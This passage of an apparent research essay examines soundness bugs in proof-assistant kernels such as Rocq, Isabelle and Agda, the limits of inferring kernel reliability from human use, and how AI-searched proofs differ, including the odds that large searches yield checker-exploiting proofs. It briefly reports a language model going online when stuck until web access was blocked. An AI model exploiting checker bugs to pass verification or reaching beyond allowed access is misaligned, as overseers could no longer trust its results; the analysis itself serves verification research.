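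Suppose file A requires level `u` to lie below level `v`, and file B loads A without receiving this constraint and requires `v` to lie below `u`. Each file is fine on its own, but together they are contradictory, which can let a universe paradox back in. The bug affected versions 8.2 to 8.4, and Tassi's fix is dated 5 March 2014. The developers judged that someone could exploit it by mistake.

Nothing in the entry suggests that a theorem in Mathematical Components was false, which would have required another file to add a conflicting constraint. But the library had evidently reached the faulty code, and a second checker found the problem in one run after years of ordinary compilation had given no sign of it. In at least 27 of the 55 entries, the developers record that coqchk was unaffected, mostly because it has no fast evaluators. At least eleven entries list affected versions of coqchk,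 so it wouldn't have caught every bug.

A newer example comes from experts on Rocq, the developers of MetaRocq, which formalizes Rocq's theory inside Rocq. The release notes for MetaRocq's *v1.4 9.0.1* include a fix for a proof that had used a hole in Rocq's guard checker. The developers had presumably written the proof in good faith, and the kernel had accepted it because of the hole. They were able to repair the proof, so the theorem still stands. This human-written proof was in the bug's trigger set, which weakens the assumption that only someone trying to break the kernel will trigger such a bug.

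The guard check still caused problems after the 2024 edition of the list. Rocq (2025) lists the repair of inconsistencies caused by guard checking first among the main changes in version 9.1, released in September 2025. The change log for that version has six kernel fixes. Four removed an inconsistency, three of them in the guard check and one in modules. In one of the guard check bugs, the kernel had failed to look for illegal recursive calls in some arguments of a recursive function. A fifth fix concerned a conflict between the guard check and propositional extensionality, the axiom that logically equivalent statements are equal. Rocq's developers had already tightened the guard check in October 2014 to remove a conflict with the same axiom that had gone unnoticed since version 6.1.

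The change log lists who wrote these fixes but not who found the bugs. The fixes came before the Rocq bugs that AI systems found in 2026.

### Isabelle and the HOL systems

In January 2012 Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, replied that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work. He had often seen work ruined by a model that didn't fit reality, a wrong axiom or a proof of something beside the point.

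Some apparent soundness problems in Isabelle come from the way people use it. Isabelle checks proofs in parallel and can continue with later steps on the assumption that an unfinished one will succeed. A student once submitted almost entirely incorrect work because he didn't know that one such step was stuck, which the interface marks only with a color. The kernel had not accepted anything false, and running the whole file from the command line would have exposed the problem.

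Paulson has decades of experience, so his reply is good evidence about how much damage soundness bugs did. It is weaker evidence about how many bugs existed, because nobody may ever notice a bug that leads to an invalid proof of a true theorem, and such a bug doesn't spoil the work.

Mark Adams, who develops a small prover called HOL Zero, replied in the same thread that most or perhaps every HOL system had at some stage made errors in delicate operations such as substitution. He thought the remaining risk in the inference kernels was "probably quite small because they get used so much", but he pointed to unsoundnesses found in the 1990s and asked developers to publish every soundness-related fault they discovered. HOL Zero's website had such a list, including faults he had found himself, and he paid $100 for each new one. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams wrote that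 virtually all theorem provers had been unsound in some earlier version, and he named HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar.

Paulson and Adams were partly discussing different things. Adams's concerns included ways to mislead readers through how formulas are displayed and ways to tamper with the running program. He said he could prove `False` in HOL Light in about five lines of its programming language without leaving a trace. John Harrison's proof about the HOL Light kernel doesn't cover this because it concerns the rules of inference. Makarius Wenzel, another Isabelle developer, replied that developers could easily close several of these gaps in Isabelle if they mattered in practice, but that there were more important things to do. Adams expected the gaps to matter once companies paid contractors for proofs, because some contractors would be tempted to cheat.

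### Agda and the limits of bug lists

Agda is a proof assistant and programming language whose logic resembles Rocq's. Its developers have no file like Rocq's, but their issue tracker has a label called "false". The label is for proofs of the empty type, the counterpart of `False`, that Agda accepts without settings already known to be unsafe.

Users seem to have found some of Agda's bugs through ordinary experimentation. In May 2009 Dan Doel was playing with Agda when it accepted a proof that every function is injective, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output. A function that always returns zero is a counterexample. Sicard-Ramírez (2009), in *Proof of False*, replied that the bug had been fixed three hours earlier. A few months later, Danielsson (2010), in *Agda with the excluded middle is inconsistent ?*, suspected that another proof of false would not be too hard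 to find for anyone who wanted to look.

A known soundness bug can also stay open. Agda's sized types attach a size to data so that Agda can check that recursive functions terminate. Pitts (2020), in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)*, reported that his enthusiasm for them faded when he learned that they can be used to prove that true equals false. When another user asked whether this was possible even under `--safe`, the option meant to exclude unsound features, Pitts confirmed that it was and attached an example. Later that year, Cockx (2020), in *any known proof of ⊥ that does not syntactically use ∞ ?*, referred a questioner to the "false" label for all known cases. Agda 2.6.2 stopped allowing sized types under `--safe` because of several known soundness problems.

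These records can't be used to rank the systems. Rocq's 55 entries include library axioms and faults in coqchk. Agda's label excludes bugs that require a setting known to be unsafe, and Adams counted misleading displays. The systems also differ in how many users they have and how many people read the kernel code and record the bugs they find. A long list may result from a buggy kernel or from a productive month of bug-finding by Gilbert and Pédrot.

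Even Rocq's careful list has gaps. The developers mention bugs in beta releases "from memory" and others in versions 8.0 and 8.1 that they never classified. One exploit is marked as possibly lost, and the developers still need to find the example for another again. Coq 8.8.1 was announced with four critical fixes, but only three entries give it as the version with the fix. The fix for Gonthier's bug also appears twice, the second time among bugs that may not have been exploitable.

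A bug's classification can also change while the code stays the same. Jason Gross found that `Print Assumptions` misses some unsafe settings when Rocq copies a module's contents into another definition. Rocq's developers recorded this as an open bug with moderate risk for people who don't run coqchk. A security advisory, VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, treats the same behavior as a vulnerability. It describes how a dependency could prove `False`, hide the proof in a module and still pass the audit that users rely on.

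## How much does long bug-free human use prove?

A list of known bugs covers only the faults that somebody found. People who trust a kernel usually also point to everything it has checked without trouble, which for Mathlib alone is more than 300,000 declarations. Engineers estimate how low the failure rate of a reactor protection system or aircraft control is after a long run with no failures. Their methods give a figure for a kernel too, but only under assumptions that proof checking often breaks.

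### A bound from a clean record

Software doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli observed that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random only because its inputs are unpredictable. The same holds for a kernel, which should give the same result every time it checks the same declaration. A kernel's failure rate is therefore always specific to a particular mix of inputs.

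Reliability engineers call that mix the operational profile, which for a proof checker is the distribution of its inputs. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. In slides, Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone system in which 18 per cent of operations are answered voice calls with no pager and 15 per cent are fax calls. He wanted developers to divide their effort according to use, which sensibly leaves the rarest operations with the least attention.

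Let Q be the input distribution of human users and P that of a prover. Let B be the trigger set of a bug, or of all the bugs still in the kernel combined. Then Q(B) is the chance that a human user's declaration falls in B. Let d be the chance that somebody notices when this happens.

Each human declaration leads to a noticed failure with probability Q(B)·d. Write q for this product. If n declarations are independent draws from Q, the chance that nobody notices anything is

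(1 − q)ⁿ

To get a 95 per cent bound, we keep only those values of q for which such a clean record would have at least a 5 per cent chance. Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), the chance of a clean record is never more than e^(−qn). So any value we keep must satisfy

e^(−qn) ≥ 0.05, and therefore qn ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3

This gives the bound

Q(B)·d ≤ 3/n

If the true rate of noticed failures were higher than 3/n, fewer than one record in 20 would be this clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what we believed beforehand.

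*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the same formula to nuclear protection systems, which must shut a reactor down when something goes wrong. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so 4,600 tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands through the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to support that claim.

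Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to start from an observer's prior beliefs. For an observer with no prior opinion, they find that after a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count declarations instead of hours, then after 300,000 clean declarations there is a one in two chance that the next 300,000 will also be clean, and a one in eleven chance that the next three million will be. Both figures assume that the new declarations come from the same distribution as the old ones and that somebody would notice every failure.

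### Triggers nobody notices

The clean record limits the product Q(B)·d, so we have to divide by d to limit Q(B) itself:

Q(B) ≤ 3/(n·d)

If n = 300,000, about the size of Mathlib, and somebody notices every trigger (d = 1), then human authors trigger a bug at most once in 100,000 declarations. If people notice only one trigger in a hundred (d = 0.01), the bound is one in 1,000. The library could then contain 300 declarations that the kernel should have rejected, and a record with no noticed failures would still not be surprising enough to rule this out.

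Both values of d are invented, and nobody seems to have measured d for any kernel. But d is probably small for many bugs, because mathematicians mostly formalize true theorems. An invalid proof of a true theorem looks fine to its author, and later proofs that cite the theorem work too. The MetaRocq proof that relied on a hole in the guard checker was of this kind. An author who proved something obviously false would notice, but honest authors rarely try to prove false statements.

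The value of d also varies from bug to bug. It was high for the long-multiplication error that BigN users soon ran into, and low for the bug that left universe constraints out of Rocq's compiled files.

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the bound in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, requires an adequate way of detecting failures. A reactor protection system easily meets this condition, because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. A kernel is used to find out whether a proof is correct, and the proof's author usually has no better way to decide that than running the kernel.

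Judging whether each answer is right is a bigger obstacle than running enough tests. Butler and Finelli show that testing is impractical for some aircraft software. If the limit is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, a system that just meets it would be expected to run for 1.14 million years before failing once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Kernels check most declarations in far less than ten hours, and a program could send billions of declarations to a kernel. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to judge every answer right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. This made it more important to ask whether the oracle, which judges the answers, can be trusted.

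An independent checker can raise d. If a second kernel lacks the bug, it will reject the invalid declarations that the first one accepted, however plausible their theorems are. Rerunning old proofs through it adds evidence without any new proofs. Tassi's run of coqchk on Mathematical Components did this for the missing universe constraints. This helps only with bugs that the second checker doesn't share.

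### Building the same library again

The bound also requires the n declarations to be independent, so building the same version of Mathlib from scratch a thousand times doesn't tighten it. Each build sends the kernel the same declarations and gets the same verdicts, so n stays at 300,000. Counting all 300 million checks would wrongly give a bound of one in 100 million.

Rebuilding a finished library can expose faults that depend on timing or memory, and it shows whether a new release of the kernel still accepts the old proofs. But it is a poor test of soundness, because a soundness bug shows only when the kernel receives something invalid. The front end catches most human mistakes before they reach the kernel, and authors remove the rest before they publish. Almost every declaration in the library is therefore one the kernel should accept, so even a kernel that accepted everything would pass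 the test.

Even different declarations are not fully independent. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) models the safety record of self-driving vehicles as a series of independent trials and suggests a single trip as one possible unit. The choice of unit matters because what happens in one second of driving is closely tied to what happens in the next. Proofs in the same file are related in a similar way. An author who uses an unusual feature probably uses it many times in one project, and one who avoids it may do so for a whole career. Triggers then come in clusters, so a record with no triggers is more likely than the formula implies. If Mathlib's 300,000 declarations were equivalent to only 3,000 independent ones (again an invented figure), the bound with d = 1 would rise to one in 1,000.

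Kernels also change, and a record of bug-free use applies only to the version that was used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a program. The only way they know to gain confidence in a repair from observation is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

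A kernel's record of bug-free use still counts for a new version if the change only makes the kernel reject more. Every declaration that the new version accepts would also have passed the old one, so the change can't add inputs that trigger a soundness bug. Many soundness fixes are roughly of this kind. Changes made for speed are not, since they replace the code that decides whether two expressions are equal, and the new code may accept things the old code refused. Several of Rocq's bugs were introduced this way.

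### Carrying the bound over to a prover

So far all the declarations have come from people. To say something about a prover, we have to compare P with Q on the trigger set. Let M be the largest value of P(b)/Q(b) for any declaration b in B. Then

P(B) = sum of P(b) over B = sum of (P(b)/Q(b))·Q(b) ≤ M·Q(B)

Together with the earlier bound this gives

P(B) ≤ 3M/(n·d)

If the prover sends each declaration that triggers a bug at most twice as often as people do, its failure rate is at most twice theirs. If it sends some of them up to a thousand times as often, the bound rises to a thousand times the human rate. Human use puts no limit on failures from declarations that only the prover sends, so the prover could fail every time it sends one.

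The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody knows B. We would have to find the largest ratio over all declarations, but nearly every long declaration is unique. Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this problem by sorting inputs into classes, such as the different kinds of reactor incident, and assuming that each class has its own fixed chance of failure. The scale factor is then the largest ratio of a class's frequency in operation to its frequency in testing.

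Their numerical example has five classes and 3,000 tests with no failures. The rarest class received six tests, or 0.2 per cent of the total. If real use has the same mix of classes as the tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. If the rare class instead makes up 10.2 per cent of real use, 51 times its share of the tests, the approximate bound rises to 51 in 1,000, although the software and test results are the same. An exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of the rare class, a tenth of the original total, lowers the worst case to about 2.2 in 1,000.

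Bug-free use can prove much less about a kernel. As an invented example, suppose people use some feature of inductive types once in 10 million declarations, and a tenth of these uses trigger a bug. Then Q(B) is one in 100 million. In a library of 300,000 declarations, the expected number of triggers is 0.003, so there is about a 99.7 per cent chance of none. There is a 97 per cent chance that the library never uses the feature. Even 30 million declarations would have a 74 per cent chance of containing no trigger.

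A prover that uses the same feature once in 100 declarations, and triggers the bug equally often when it does, has a P(B) of one in 1,000. It should trigger the bug about ten times in its first 10,000 declarations, and the chance of no triggers in that many declarations is less than one in 20,000. Here M is 100,000, so with n = 300,000 and d = 1 the bound on P(B) is exactly 1. So the human record, though genuine and bug-free, doesn't rule out a kernel that fails on every declaration the prover sends.

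The ratio can also favor the prover. A prover that only proved simple facts about small numbers would probably trigger fewer bugs than people do, so the human record would overestimate its chance of triggering one. Whether M is large depends on what a particular prover sends to the checker, which its developers could count, at least for features they know to look for.

There is, however, a reason to expect large ratios on the bugs that remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that during testing, faults that show themselves often tend to do so early, so people fix them first and the ones left over rarely appear under the existing pattern of use. In one study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also describe a command and control system where raising the estimated time between failures from 289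 to 1,054 units increased the total testing time from 6,380 to 74,364, so it took almost twelve times the testing to get less than four times the reliability.

Years of human use have filtered a kernel's bugs in the same way. The bugs that people regularly triggered and noticed have been fixed, so the remaining ones are in places where Q is small, d is small, or both. A prover with a different distribution has no particular tendency to avoid the places where Q is small. The filtering that gave the kernel its good record with people therefore also makes that record a poor guide to how it handles other inputs.

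### "Proven in use"

The safety standard IEC 61508 uses the term "proven in use" for a component whose past operation is offered as evidence for putting it into a new product. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating safety-critical software, nearly 500,000 operating hours without a failure can support 99 per cent confidence in the lowest reliability level that the standard recognizes for critical hardware, one failure in 100,000 hours. This requires that the software never changed during those hours, that its environment and inputs were distributed exactly as they will be in future, and that somebody would have detected any failure.

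These are nearly the conditions that the formulas above require, and kernels have trouble meeting each one. A widely used kernel changes between releases, bugs can be triggered without anyone noticing, and the inputs change when provers start sending them. The chapter's author firmly rejects the idea that relaxing the conditions slightly would reduce confidence only slightly. A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes every day will very likely carry 41, but software has many sharp decision points, so a small change in its inputs can greatly change what it does. For example, a routine that handles 64 binary digits correctly may fail at 65.

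Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add that engineers in other fields can often compensate for uncertainty by overbuilding. These engineers test a part under heavier loads than it will meet in use, and then trust it under normal ones. This works only if load can be measured, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no measure for software that would let an assessor relate one environment to another. They mention that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly from site to site.

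Bishop and Povyakalo's method addresses part of this objection, because it converts a bound for one profile into a bound for another when both profiles are known and the classes are right. For proof checkers, even the human profile is only partly known. For example, nobody could calculate a scale factor for a bug in the code that handles nested types without a count of the nested types in Mathlib.

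IEC 61508 doesn't rely on past operation alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. To conclude that software is that reliable, an assessor must already have strong reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but is willing to test for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that the median is about a million hours.

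Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish a low failure rate from the probability of perfection, the chance that software has no faults at all. Simple design, careful reading and formal proof are evidence of perfection, but not of any particular failure rate, such as one in a million. Unlike a failure rate, perfection doesn't depend on who is using the kernel. If B, the set of inputs that trigger a bug, is empty, then P(B) is zero for every input distribution P. Harrison's verified model of the HOL Light kernel supports a claim of perfection. Long bug-free use supports it much less well, because a kernel whose bugs are triggered only by inputs people don't write would have the same clean record.

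But Rocq's list of bugs shows that many releases of its kernel were not perfect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to quantify how much confidence a proof about a kernel deserves.

### Doesn't any large library run the whole kernel?

Defenders of the human record can reasonably reply that even very strange declarations from a prover pass through the same few thousand lines of kernel code as human-written ones. Checking a large library probably runs nearly all of these lines, most of them millions of times. If each line works, it shouldn't matter where the declarations come from.

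Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, turns this intuition into a theory. He divides a program into segments, stretches of code that always run from start to finish, and counts how often each one runs in testing and in operation. A segment that runs ten times as often in operation as in testing contributes a factor of ten. The program's scale factor is the average of these factors, weighted by segment length. A prover that uses the kernel's lines in roughly the same proportions as people do would therefore have a scale factor near 1, even if none of its declarations looked like human ones.

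He tested the theory on a program that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He generated 10,000 sets of readings in each of three ways: spread evenly over the possible range, concentrated in the middle, or concentrated at the extremes. From the number of times each segment ran, he calculated how much the failure bound would change for every pairing of the three.

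| Readings used in testing | Operation: even | Operation: extremes | Operation: middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Extremes | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Middle | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 |

A change of use hardly affects a program tested on evenly spread readings, but it enormously affects one tested on middling readings, since much of the code deals with readings near the limits. Six of the 140 segments that could run never ran in the tests on middling readings. Bishop also measured the failure rates of 12 known faults in the program. Switching from middling to evenly spread readings greatly increased the failures, but they stayed within the predicted bound. He got consistent results from a second program, from the European Space Agency, which had 28 known faults.

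So the reply has some experimental support, provided that human proofs exercise the kernel evenly. Anyone could check whether they do by instrumenting a kernel to count how often each segment runs, then running Mathlib through it. Bishop recommends extra tests for the segments that run rarely.

But the theory assumes that each fault sits in a single segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs, and he calls these assumptions debatable. He notes that the second fails if the segment runs equally often but receives more of the values that make it go wrong. The invented kernel that compares only the last 64 digits of a numeral is an extreme case, because the topologists run the faulty line constantly and never see it fail.

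Counting how often code runs also can't reveal missing code. Several of Rocq's guard-check bugs were missing checks, and a library can run every line of a kernel without exposing such a bug.

Combinations of conditions are the hardest case for the reply. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that software usually fails on particular and unobvious combinations of events, where a mechanical part would fail under too much of some identifiable stress. Rocq's list of critical bugs, which Debian also distributes, has several examples:

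- In versions 8.13.0 to 8.14.0, a fault in the two fast evaluators required a built-in array, floating-point numbers inside it, and an expression in the same array whose value was not yet known. The developers give the risk as none without this mixture and "critical" with it.
- From 8.11.0 to 8.17.1, floating-point numbers together with the native-code evaluator could lead to a proof of `False`, because the evaluator could read a function back as an arbitrary number.
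- From 8.11.0 to 8.18.0, a built-in operation declared in a module's interface counted as equal to anything when the kernel checked the module against the interface. The developers rate the risk as high for interfaces with such a declaration and low for everyone else. coqchk had the same fault.
- From 8.12 to 8.15, the kernel could miscalculate how the universe levels of certain inductive types relate. It did so only if the user had declared the types inside a section, a block of definitions with shared variables, and had turned on an option that lets a type move between levels.

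One project could make heavy use of arrays and another of floating-point numbers, and between them they might run all the code involved in the first of these bugs, but neither would trigger it. The evaluators' code for each feature could work well on its own even if the two relied on conflicting assumptions.

Line coverage helps little here, because a library can use two features often without ever combining them. Suppose that two features each appear in one declaration out of 1,000, independently of each other. A library of 300,000 declarations uses each about 300 times, so it probably runs the code for both thoroughly. But on average only 0.3 declarations contain both, and there is a 74 per cent chance that none does. The average and the chance are the same for a combination of three independent features that each appear in one declaration out of 100, although the library uses each about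 3,000 times.

Real features are not independent. People often use some of them together, so a large library tests those pairs well. They may never use others in the same declaration, because those features belong to different fields or habits. A program that combines features regardless of field or habit would reach many of these untested pairs, even if it used each feature no more often than people do.

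How much long bug-free use proves depends on the kernel. HOL Light's handful of inference rules can interact in few ways, and a large library may well exercise most of those interactions. A kernel with 20 features that can affect one another has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of features. Mathlib's 300,000 declarations are concentrated on the combinations that mathematicians find useful, so they may leave many others untested.

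## How do machine-searched proofs differ from human ones?

A machine-searched proof comes from a program that generates many candidates and keeps those the checker accepts. A candidate may be a single proof step in Mathlib's style or a whole file of code containing metaprograms. Human authors are constrained by the front end, house rules and suspicion of strange proofs. Which of these constraints still apply to a prover depends on how it produces its proofs, and so does whether it tries combinations of kernel features that people don't use.

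### Which human filters remain

Some machine proofs involve no language model. An outside solver settles a narrow question, such as whether two formulas about 64-bit numbers always agree, and writes a certificate, a record of its reasoning that another program can check. A tactic then replays the certificate inside the proof assistant. People wrote the code that translates certificates into declarations, so the declarations are repetitive and unlikely to contain a strange inductive type or universe level. But a certificate can run to millions of steps, and no person reads it or abandons it for taking too long, so it can put an unusual load on the kernel's evaluators. Some tactics avoid this load by running a certificate checker as compiled code.

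A language model that writes ordinary tactic proofs is closer to a human author. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes one such model, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a statement, it writes a complete Lean proof, which Lean then compiles. The proof passes through the parser, the elaborator and the tactics before anything reaches the kernel, so a malformed inductive type of the kind behind change #14582 can't get through. The model also uses the same tactics and library lemmas as human authors, but no author or reviewer asks why a proof worked.

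Tree search builds a proof one tactic at a time. A model proposes several tactics for the current goal, Lean runs each one, and the program continues from those that didn't fail. The front end still filters everything, but the search budgets are much larger. Ren and colleagues list a budget of 256 × 32 × 600, or about 4.9 million, for a tree-search prover called InternLM2.5-StepProver. The provers in their comparison that write whole proofs used at most 25,600 attempts per problem, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the larger one counts single steps. But if the model gives some small probability to a tactic that no person would try on a given goal, a search of that size will probably try it.

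Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In each round of training, Ren and colleagues had the model write 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. A candidate earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and training made the rewarded kind of output more likely. The model therefore keeps the human habits it started with only as long as other habits don't get more proofs accepted. Early in training, Ren and colleagues also penalized proofs that departed from the model's own plan of intermediate lemmas. Like a house rule, this penalty limited how a proof could be written, but it applied to the outline of the argument and not to the kernel features the proof used.

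Agents have the most freedom. *OpenProver* (2026) describes a system whose language models can search Mathlib by meaning, check any snippet of Lean, and store snippets for later use. The system repairs failed proofs until Lean accepts one or the budget runs out. Unless its designers prevent this, a tool that checks arbitrary Lean code will also run metaprograms, which can hand declarations straight to the kernel. The agent can therefore bypass any filtering by the front end. The remaining protection is that the model learned mostly from code that proves theorems with tactics, and it has little reason to do anything else when proving an ordinary theorem.

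### Longer proofs, more automation

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares Mathlib and two other human-written libraries with four written by AI systems. It counts a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it, and as AI-generated if it had little or no line-by-line review. The comparison is therefore partly between reviewed and unreviewed code.

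One measure is the inline claim, an intermediate fact that the author states and proves inside a larger proof, usually with the tactic `have`. The author could instead state it as a separate lemma, which other proofs could cite.

| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Theorems with at least one | Text in declarations used exactly once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
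| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 10% | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 15% | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 21% | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 25% | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 30% | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 37% | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 49% | 61% | 37.1% |

The median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. The closest pair is CSLib, which is human-written, and CSLib Frontier, which is AI-generated and builds on it. Both cover computer science, and their median proofs are 12 and 34 tokens long.

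The difference in proof structure may come from the proofs' purpose as much as from who or what wrote them. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, kept outside the main library, has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same rate as Tau Ceti. The rate also varies by a factor of 17 across Mathlib's subject areas. The difference in private declarations is harder to explain by purpose, because only 3.3 per cent of the archive's declarations are private.

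An inline claim mainly gives the kernel a larger term to check. The kernel checks a separate lemma once and then looks it up by name, while an inline claim sits inside one big expression with more variables in scope. The load is different, but the census gives no evidence that it comes closer to any trigger set. Asher and Pellegrino left metaprogramming out of their counts and didn't report how many nested or mutual types the AI systems had defined.

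Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured proof terms. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects, with about 36,000 theorems, from a library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI published, and compared their proof terms with those in the version of Mathlib the projects were written for.

He began with source text, using a simple statistical model like the one Hellendoorn and colleagues had applied to Rocq. After training on Mathlib, the model needed 5.15 bits per token for unseen Mathlib code and 7.00 for OpenAI's. But 76 per cent of the gap came from identifiers, the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions, which affect readability but not how well a kernel works. The model also needed 6.67 bits for human research projects outside Mathlib, so much of the apparent strangeness of AI text is distance from Mathlib's conventions.

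The terms still differed when Aryal ignored names. He compared the mix of logical steps in OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's, using the distance between random samples of Mathlib and the rest of Mathlib as his unit. OpenAI's proofs were 5.8 units from Mathlib's, and still 3.4 to 3.9 units away when he collapsed the output of automated tactics. He did not control for subject matter in this comparison, and the mix of steps varies by subject in human proofs too.

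Aryal also tested whether intermediate claims are useful. One can remove a claim by copying its proof to every place that uses it. If the claim was useful, the copies make the whole proof longer. Doing this shortened 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs and 13 per cent of Mathlib's. Ren and colleagues print a proof of a 1963 Olympiad problem about cosines that shows how this happens. At least four of its intermediate claims state that a cosine equals itself, each proved by `rfl`.

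A proof can repeat the same reasoning in several places. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof would be if it established every repeated piece once and reused it, and what share of that saving its author had achieved. Mathlib's authors achieved 73 per cent and OpenAI's system 31 per cent. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures were 86 and 55 per cent.

The extra length comes mostly from automated tactics, which build long terms and which OpenAI's proofs call more often than Mathlib's do. Much of this output probably follows templates that human users of the same tactics have already sent to the kernel many times, so a machine proof ten times as long doesn't necessarily exercise ten times as much of the kernel. But automation produces a larger share of the terms in these proofs, which could make it easier to trigger a bug that depends on a term's size or nesting depth.

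Nobody seems to have counted how often proofs use brute-force computation across a whole library, so there are only examples. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat, the pseudonymous poster GasStationManager (2025) looked at the model Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. Eleven of them used `native_decide`, a tactic that Mathlib's linter flags because it relies on compiled code. At least one use was harmless, since it only counted the members of a small set. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solution to another miniF2F problem, about how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, passed the checkers but needed a lot of computation and memory. A person might have avoided such a proof for that reason alone.

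According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), bugs in native code generation have already led to proofs of `False`, so benchmarks should forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

### When the machine's proofs were shorter

Machine-searched proofs can be shorter than human ones. Stérin's *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (February 2026) reports experiments that he and Yannick Forster ran with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The largest used an existing Rocq proof of the value of BB(4), the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with four states and two symbols can take before it halts. Stérin asked the model to prove the 260 lemmas in the development. It proved 258, and 70 per cent of its proofs were shorter than the originals. On average they were 20 per cent shorter.

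The original proof was almost certainly in the model's training data. Stérin shuffled and obfuscated the development. He also blocked web access because the model had gone online in early runs when it got stuck. Only four of the 258 proofs matched the originals, and each was one or two lines of boilerplate.

Others in the thread doubted line count as a measure. Snir Broshi sampled five of the shorter proofs and found that each mostly joined the original's lines with semicolons. Stérin agreed that the metric is vague and expected most of the proofs to make the same argument more compactly. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard thought the result intriguing and said that nobody was seeing shorter machine proofs in pure mathematics.

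Broshi's objection weakens the claim about quality but supports the claim that the gap is small. If a machine proof differs from the human one mainly in punctuation, the two give the kernel nearly the same term. People had also fixed the definitions and the statements of all 260 lemmas, so the model had no reason to invent an inductive type. Using a model only to fill in proofs within a human design therefore keeps the kernel's inputs much closer to human-written ones than asking it for a whole library. In a smaller Lean experiment, the model devised its own intermediate lemmas when asked to prove that a program in the language Fractran never stops.

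Aryal recalls that as early as 2021, more than a third of the proofs found by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's and had smaller terms.

### Searching until something passes

Two provers that write in the same style can still differ in how many candidates they throw away. Suppose that each try has a small chance p of passing because of a bug in the checker, and that the tries are independent. The chance that none of N tries does so is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one such exploit is

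1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a one in a million chance of hitting the bug (an invented figure), a person who makes ten attempts at a theorem has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting it. A program that makes a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance.

The theorem's difficulty matters as much as the number of tries. Let q be the chance per try of finding an honest proof. Of all the outputs the checker accepts, the expected share that are exploits is

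p / (p + q)

If the theorem is easy and one try in ten succeeds honestly, only one accepted output in 100,000 is an exploit. If the theorem is hard and one try in 10 million succeeds honestly, about 91 per cent of accepted outputs are exploits. If the statement is false, no try can succeed honestly, so every accepted output is an exploit. The share of exploits doesn't depend on the number of tries, because more tries make an accepted output more likely but not more trustworthy.

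The same arithmetic applies to human authors in principle, but they make few attempts and seldom keep trying to prove a statement once they suspect it is false.

Benchmark runs can be large enough for this to start to matter. Ren and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts on each of 649 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, or up to about 665,000 attempts in total. If p were one in a million for every attempt, the chance of at least one exploit in a run of that size would be about 49 per cent.

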